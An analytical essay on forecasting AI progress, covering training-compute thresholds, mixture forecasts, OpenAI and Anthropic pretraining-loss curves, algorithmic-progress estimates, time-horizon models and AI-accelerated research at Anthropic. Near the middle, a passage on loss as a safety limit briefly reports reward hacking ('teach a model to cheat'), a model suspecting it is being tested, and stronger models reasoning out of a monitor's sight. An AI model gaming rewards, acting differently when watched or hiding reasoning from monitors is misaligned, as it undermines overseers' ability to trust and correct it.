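Epoch AI and Transformer both argue that the slowdown is temporary. Developers held back partly because chips were scarce and post-training offered cheaper gains, and neither reason should last. The shortage has already eased a lot. A training run on 200,000 chips would have used 40% of OpenAI's chips at the start of 2025, but only about a ninth of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents the company had by the end of that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that site alone could perform 10^27 FLOP in 19 days and 10^28 in a little over six months.

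There is also some evidence that pre-training is improving quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain this, but so could better algorithms.

However, companies that have the hardware won't necessarily use it for one enormous run. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet observers didn't judge it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. High-quality data and good problems for post-training may also be scarce. Epoch AI's timing now looks doubtful for at least one company. By its reasoning, the easy gains from post-training should have been running out by late 2026, but most of Anthropic's models that year still came from runs below 10^26.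 McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects AI to speed up the search for them.

Developers may also hold back deliberately. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. A six-week delay hardly affects a forecast of several years, but a longer joint pause by several developers would affect it a great deal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits and stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough.

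The hardware argument is therefore better evidence about how large the next increase in training compute will be than about when it will happen. The longer developers hold back while data centres grow, the larger the training run they could start when they change their minds.

### A forecast with more than one future

Epoch AI had seen that something like this could happen. In its May 2025 projection, it assumed that developers would keep training models in a familiar way, and it listed the effect of reasoning models on training compute as an open question among the limitations. But it didn't adjust its numbers for that uncertainty.

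A mixture forecast puts such a warning into the numbers. The forecaster describes several possible futures, gives each a probability, and works out the date of the crossing separately in each one. The chance of a crossing by date t is then

P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Each w is the probability of one future, and each F is the chance of a crossing by date t in that future.

Suppose that someone had used this method in September 2025, just after GPT-5, to forecast the first run above 10^28 FLOP.

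| Future | Weight | First run above 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 50% | around May 2027 |
| Plateau, then a jump | 30% | around December 2028 |
| Plateau | 20% | not before 2031 |

The May 2027 date comes from extending 5x annual growth from Grok 4. The jump scenario assumes that developers return to large runs in late 2026, once the easy gains from post-training are gone, and then spend about two years building the data centres they need. Going from Grok 4 to 10^28 FLOP would be a twentyfold increase, much smaller than the old hundredfold step between GPT generations. For both dates, we can use a bell curve with a standard deviation of five months, which is about how far a twofold error in Grok 4's estimated compute would move the date at 5x annual growth. The weights are judgements chosen for illustration.

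The mixture gives these probabilities:

| Period | Chance that the first crossing falls in it |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 9% |
| First half of 2027 | 22% |
| Second half of 2027 | 16% |
| First half of 2028 | 7% |
| Second half of 2028 | 12% |
| First half of 2029 | 11% |
| July 2029 to the end of 2030 | 3% |
| Not before 2031 | 20% |

The median is March 2028, almost exactly at the lowest point between the two peaks. The chance of a crossing that month is about 1%, compared with 4% in May 2027 and 2.4% in December 2028. An agency that planned for the median would probably be about ten months late if growth continued and nine months early if there was a plateau and then a jump.

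A single bell curve with the same average and spread would not show this. It would put a 17% chance on the first half of 2028, about two and a half times the mixture's figure.

The median is also unstable. Moving five percentage points of probability from the jump to continued growth brings it forward to December 2027, and moving five points the other way pushes it back to July 2028. Nobody can judge these weights to within five points, so a forecaster who reported only the median might move the date by seven months after barely changing their view. The two peaks are much more useful to report because they stay in the same places.

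A mixture also makes it easier to update the forecast on new evidence. If growth had continued at 5x, somebody should have passed 10^27 FLOP around December 2025, but a year later no such run is publicly known. If developers disclosed all their runs, the absence of one this large would reduce the probability of the growth future from 50% to less than 1%. If there is an even chance that a run of that size would have stayed secret, the probability falls only to 33%, while the probability of the jump rises to 40% and that of the lasting plateau to 27%. In that case, the median forecast becomes eight months later, November 2028.

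## The OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves: how algorithms change what a compute level means

A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can outperform an older one trained with five times as much, because developers keep learning to get more from each operation. How fast they learn determines how long a fixed compute threshold keeps covering models with the same abilities. Outsiders find that speed hard to measure, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published the pretraining loss of their models, which companies usually keep secret.

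### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability. We look up the probability it gave to "chocolate" and take the negative of its natural logarithm. Averaging over all N tokens in a test text gives

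loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means it gave the right token a geometric average probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

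Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A program can give likely tokens shorter codes, so better predictions mean smaller files. At those losses, text would take 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training better compressors, and that the many other techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

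### Two curves on different scales

OpenAI's curve covers 13 models. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and barely changed for almost three years afterward. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The loss then fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the recent decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one.

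Anthropic's curve bends less. 机器之心 gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fable 5.2 has since reached 0.237, and Anthropic's best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. The loss fell by 0.018 a year between the first two models and by 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the unreleased model. The later rate would be lower if the comparison ended with Fable 5.2, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on the unreleased model. The comparison also mixes release dates with the date of an unreleased model, and the released models had probably existed inside Anthropic for some time before their release.

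The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly, because OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase while Anthropic used different data, and some text is easier to predict. For example, Claude 1's loss is less than half that of GPT-6.2 Astra, although Claude 1 is obviously not the better model.

Even the values within one curve may not be fully comparable. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can produce fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published values don't correct for the change. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same text, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would understate its improvement over GPT-4.

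Some critics also suspect that a test on code favors recent models, because developers train them on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of 19 models with public weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. Losses on the three correlated strongly, so the choice of text probably matters little for the overall trend.

The bigger problem for anyone setting a threshold is that the curves plot loss against time, whereas Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that, we can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If that is right, the steep decline partly reflects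 delayed gains, and forecasters shouldn't extrapolate it far.

Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that better methods account for much of the improvement. But it doesn't rule out a large increase in compute from a much lower starting point.

### Loss leaves out reinforcement learning

Developers measure pretraining loss before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, write code and act as an assistant. To show how much this leaves out, Anthropic compared loss with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into a single scale. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 reports:

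| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The three Sonnet models gained more than ten points with no visible change in loss, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, so small differences in score between the companies' models mean little.

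Loss and capability scores have also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then, and when it began to fall quickly in 2026, ECI showed no matching acceleration. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as extended reasoning, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis.

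A break in the industry's trend may also come from a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing comment thread, points out that progress sped up in 2024 for OpenAI's models but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. A forecaster who treated these as two doublings of the whole frontier would expect progress at four times the original pace, which neither company has achieved.

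### How fast do algorithms improve?

To compare better methods with more computing, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If a developer can now reach a given level of ability with a quarter of the FLOP it needed a year ago, the efficiency gain is 4. A run of 10^26 FLOP today then has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26, measured in last year's FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the yearly growth of that gain. The term is a little misleading because it also covers gains from better training data.

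Epoch AI's well-known estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year (range 1.8x to 5.3x). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites it alongside two similar figures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4x in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3x from the falling price of AI.

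Newer estimates are often higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and says the guess might change from day to day. Published estimates for pre-training alone run from 1.1x to 300x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16x to 60x for models catching up to a level that another model has already reached.

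Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's analysis takes each level of ability, finds the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fits a line through them. This can make progress look faster than it was at the frontier, because a company catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its outputs. The same happens if the first model at some level used more compute than it needed, since the line then starts too high. Each line also has only a few points, and Epoch AI mentions one that implied progress of 30,000x a year, which is not credible.

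Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which uses more information but depends on the model's assumptions. One such analysis assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date. A critic calculated that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Price-based estimates instead measure what it costs to reach a benchmark score. That cost falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, even if training requires as much compute as before. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects by using only open models, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. But a developer can also train a small, cheap-to-run model for longer, which lowers the price while raising training compute.

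How much compute an algorithm appears to save also depends on the counting rules. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, kept 97% of its parent's ability with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain if we ignore the compute used to train the parent, as the European Commission's guidelines do. If we include it, distillation saved no compute for the first model, though each further model made from the same parent takes little extra compute.

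Better algorithms may also save more compute at larger scales. Researchers compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. Extrapolating the trends five orders of magnitude further, to 10^23 FLOP, gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000x, or 2.23x a year.

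### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that an ability requires 10^26 FLOP today and that the required compute falls by a factor of a each year. After t years it requires 10^26 / a^t, and the wait until it needs only 10^25 is

t = ln(10) / ln(a)

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^25 after | Required after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.9 years | 3.1 × 10^25 |
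| 3.5x | Near the middle of that range | 1.8 years | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 5.3x | High end of that range | 1.4 years | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 10x | Guess that includes post-training | 1.0 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16x | Low end of MIRI's catch-up estimate | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |

In two years, a model as capable as today's 10^26 models would fall below California's threshold in every row, and below the European Union's in every row but the first.

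I think the catch-up rate is closest to what regulators need, because they have to know how little compute a later developer could use to reproduce an existing ability. Unfortunately, it's also the hardest rate to measure. A cautious regulator could plan for 5.3x and treat 16x as a stress test.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3.5x a year, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by 71% annually to keep covering models with that ability. To keep covering only the largest models, it would have to raise the threshold 5x a year if training compute follows its old trend. After two years the two thresholds would be about 300 times apart. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, so forecasters should state which purpose they assume.

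The decline also varies between abilities. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a model can reach after post-training, given its pre-training compute. For each test, they fitted a curve that about 98% of models fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. They then compared newer models with curves fitted to older ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding the old curve.

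The four-test result is only weak evidence that a compute level keeps its meaning for many abilities, because it comes from comparing each period with the next, and the later periods were only three months long. If required compute halves every eight months, it falls by 23% in three months, which could easily go unnoticed. The result for mathematics is more informative, because the change was large enough to detect even over these short periods. Zhang and colleagues also found that post-training adds little on tests of knowledge but a lot on tests of reasoning. A threshold meant to catch models with dangerous reasoning skills may therefore go out of date sooner than one meant to catch models with dangerous knowledge.

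### Algorithmic progress depends on compute

Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forecasters often project the two separately and multiply them, which ignores this dependence. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, even though the size of a single training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability.

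Some gains also appear only when training runs get larger. In the transformer comparison, a 30-fold increase in compute raised the efficiency gain about fourfold. At that rate, even with no new algorithms, compute growth of 5x a year would double the measured gain annually, while growth of 2x would raise it by only a third. The exact figures apply to a design that developers abandoned years ago, but Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* concludes that new methods in general have had larger effects at larger scales.

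AI now does part of the research too. METR (2026) lists several systems that have contributed, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, but finds it hard to tell how much they matter compared with human effort, partly because people mostly report the successes. One of the few public sources of evidence is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, some with help from AI. METR (2026) warns that the contest, which trains a model with 124 million parameters on eight chips, may be very different from frontier training. Gains that appear only at large scale also wouldn't show up in the contest.

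If AI systems become a large part of the research workforce, algorithmic progress will depend even more on compute, because these systems need chips to run. Better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, which might find still better algorithms. Published estimates disagree on whether this loop would speed up or slow down.

Ignoring the connection between compute growth and algorithmic progress makes extreme outcomes look too unlikely. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each have an equal chance of growing 2x or 5x a year. If the two are independent, effective compute has a 25% chance of growing 4x a year, a 50% chance of 10x and a 25% chance of 25x. If they always move together, 4x and 25x each have a 50% chance, and 10x is impossible. Over two years, effective compute would grow 16-fold in the slowest case and 625-fold in the fastest.

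The link between compute and algorithmic progress could even be negative for the training runs that count toward legal thresholds. A developer that moves chips from final training runs to experiments makes its models smaller and its algorithms better, and OpenAI may have done this in 2025. Forecasters should therefore tie algorithmic progress to research compute and let the size of the largest run vary separately.

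### Could loss or a capability index replace FLOP?

Pachocki wants companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety limits. Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can measure it before the reinforcement learning stage, when risky behaviour may appear. Unlike FLOP, it reflects gains from better pre-training methods.

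Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit for three reasons, which 机器之心 describes in detail. The simplest is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, they could change how they end pre-training or train partly on a different objective, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a capability score is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

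The last objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pre-training misbehaved less. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Stronger pre-training also carries a risk, because such models can do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

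Ivanov's data provide a rough estimate of how much the first objection matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). So a loss threshold would also lose its meaning over time, though perhaps more slowly than a FLOP threshold. Companies were free to improve pre-training when these models came out, and a real cap would probably make them work harder on everything else.

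Another weakness of using loss for forecasting is that loss trends can change as sharply as compute trends. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, OpenAI would have reached GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in 2030, but it took 21 months. The same problem affects forecasts made today. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from its unreleased model at 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in February or March 2027 at the recent rate, and between 2028 and 2029 at the old rate.

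Capability indices come closer to what regulators care about, but developers can measure them only after training. They are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so that interval covers about five months of progress. The scale also has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain may not represent the same increase in ability near the top as near the bottom.

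An index may still be useful as a middle step. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts that predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, and forecasts that first predict a general measure of ability. The two-step approach lets a forecaster check separately whether general ability is rising as forecast and whether it still predicts the particular skill that matters.

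Forecasters can estimate FLOP several years ahead from chip production, electricity and budgets, which they can't do for loss or capability scores. I would therefore start with FLOP, convert it into ability using a wide range of rates of algorithmic progress, and narrow that range with loss and capability scores as new models appear. Outsiders could narrow it much faster if developers published training compute beside each loss value, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done.

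## A time-horizon forecast: what slower compute growth does to capability dates

To forecast capabilities from FLOP, a forecaster needs a measure of what AI systems can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, or 3.3x a year.

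Compute was also growing fast in those years. If its growth slows, Whitfill and colleagues expect the time horizon's growth to slow proportionally, which could delay some abilities by years.

### From compute to time horizon

The theory has two equations. The first links the horizon to training:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon in minutes, and C is the compute used to train the model. A is the efficiency gain from better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

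The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is how fast A rises over time t, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive. Economists have used equations of this form since the 1990s to describe how research leads to growth.

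Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If E stayed fixed, A would keep rising and its growth would slow down. If E keeps growing, progress settles at the pace where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that λ × (growth of E) = β × (growth of A). Rearranging gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At recent rates of compute growth, any gap from this pace halves within months. All these growth rates are measured on a log scale, so 4x a year is twice as fast as 2x a year.

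The next step is to work out the shape of F. For OpenAI, the time horizon and total research compute both rose along roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. That fits a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^γ, in which a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. If the effect had faded as models grew, the horizon's line would have bent while compute's stayed straight. Under a power law,

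growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute, so that C and E both grow as fast as the total. Substituting the earlier result for A gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Every term before the last is constant, so if research compute growth slowed from 4x a year to 2x, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

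We can roughly check the constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and an analysis of OpenAI's research gives a λ/β of about 0.95, so the constant is 0.454 × 1.95 ≈ 0.89. In the OpenAI data, the horizon and research compute grew at nearly the same rate, so the constant should be close to 1. The two values agree reasonably well, given that the compute figures come from tax filings and spending estimates and involve some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

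### A test on two model families

If F is a power law, models trained with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against training compute, and families with different algorithms should have lines with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in much the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

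They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The line levels off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all the Llama sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text. Enlarging a model without giving it more text uses compute inefficiently. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised the R² to 0.949. The adjusted slope is the 0.454 used above, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

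Some levelling off remained. A curve that can bend fits the data with an R² of 0.972, although the extra flexibility would improve the fit somewhat even if there were no real bend. If the bend is real, slower compute growth delays capabilities more, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last.

The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families of models. It also supports only the first equation, because models that share the same algorithms can't be used to test whether algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments.

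### Why distant milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

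If compute growth slows, agents that complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A simplified version with one sudden slowdown shows why the second delay is so much longer. Suppose the horizon's growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. Milestones due before then still arrive on time, but afterward, progress that used to take one year takes three. A milestone that was due two years after the slowdown therefore arrives six years after it, four years late.

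Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. An agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it reaches any given length 16 months later on the old trend, and those 16 months all fall in the slow period.

| Milestone | Due on the old trend | Delay | Delay if algorithms keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 0.8 years after the slowdown | 1.7 years | 5 months |
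| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2.0 years after | 4.0 years | 1.0 year |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 3.4 years after | 6.7 years | 1.7 years |

The delays in the third column are close to the two, four and seven years in the full forecast. We chose the size and date of the slowdown to fit those figures, so the match shows only that a single break can produce this pattern. With the bent line, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

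The last column shows how much the delay depends on the second equation by assuming that training compute slows just as sharply but algorithms keep improving as before. The delay for one-month tasks at 50% then shrinks from four years to one. Three quarters of the four-year delay therefore comes from the claim that less compute means slower algorithmic progress, a claim the test on Llama and Qwen doesn't address.

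### Faster progress from smaller runs

So far, the horizon has grown faster than the seven-month trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024.

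Over the same period, the compute used in the best models' final training runs hardly grew. Whether this refutes the theory depends on which measure of compute it uses. *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks* (Becker, 2025) lists training compute, experimental compute and research spending on compute as possible inputs.

Final training runs clearly don't work as the only input. A time horizon that doubles every 135 days grows 6.5x a year. With γ at 0.454, that requires effective compute to grow 62x a year. If final runs didn't grow, better algorithms must have supplied all of that growth, but Whitfill and colleagues infer algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year from the earlier data.

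Research compute explains the continued progress better, because it kept growing while the compute used for final training runs stalled. OpenAI was on course to spend 1.8 times as much on research compute in 2025 as in 2024, which would buy 2.4 times as much compute if chips became 35% more cost-effective. But this doesn't explain why progress sped up. Research compute had previously grown by roughly 3.3x a year, so if it drove progress, the horizon's growth should have slowed by about a quarter.

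Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the difference, because it lengthened the horizon far more per FLOP and so raised the constant linking horizon to compute. Epoch AI analyzed four measures of capability and found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit three of them best. On those three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

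*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If so, the theory could still be right that slower compute growth delays progress, even though its starting pace was too low. Anyone using the theory now should re-estimate its constant from recent data and allow for further changes to it.

### When AI does some of the research

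AI may also have begun to speed up research, which the second equation leaves out. That equation has no term for labour, so in the model a research team that became ten times as productive with the same chips would make no faster progress. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast no longer applies if a "software-only singularity" begins, meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more hardware.

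The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team thought a true figure of 1.3x or 3x would also be unsurprising.

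The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give values between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

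Outsiders can't check the most important steps, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The unreleased models also matter a great deal, because the released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, the company said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks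 Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The public data give an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether it has.

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, because they still have to wait for experiments. METR's Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis that some colleagues dispute, uses this formula:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

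Doubling research speed with the same compute takes 3.5 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and AI hasn't sped up the other half, each researcher gets √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much done, and research goes 1.8 times as fast.

Cotra gives a higher estimate of the increase in labour needed, perhaps tenfold. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so research has to more than double for overall progress to double. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x.

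Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their theory that gives labour a weight of about two thirds in research. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including human labour therefore changes the result little, but AI assistance could change it a lot. Kwa puts Anthropic's code output per person at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 8 times two quarters later. By the square-root rule, productivity was growing 3.2x a year. If staff also grew 1.6x a year, effective labour grew about 5x a year.

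If that continued, cutting compute growth to a third would slow the horizon's growth by only about a sixth. Models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks about five months late, rather than four years late.

Two quarters of data are weak evidence of a trend, and lines of code overstate useful work if AI writes longer or less valuable programs. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a compute slowdown would limit their work too. Five months is therefore probably too optimistic. But if METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, four years is too pessimistic, at least for a developer that is already using AI to speed up its research.

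### How precisely can METR measure the horizon?

METR finds a model's horizon by giving it tasks of many lengths and estimating the length at which it succeeds half the time. This works well only if the model fails some of the tasks. The longest task took humans about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

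Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14 hours to eight hours or 20. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long they would take a human.

The interval covers 3.7 doublings, or more than two years of progress on the seven-month trend. GPT-5's horizon was about three hours in August 2025, six months before Opus 4.6. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time over those six months was eight months, slightly longer than the old trend's seven. If it was 12 hours, the doubling time was three months, and if it was 66 hours, about six weeks. We therefore can't tell from these two models whether progress was speeding up.

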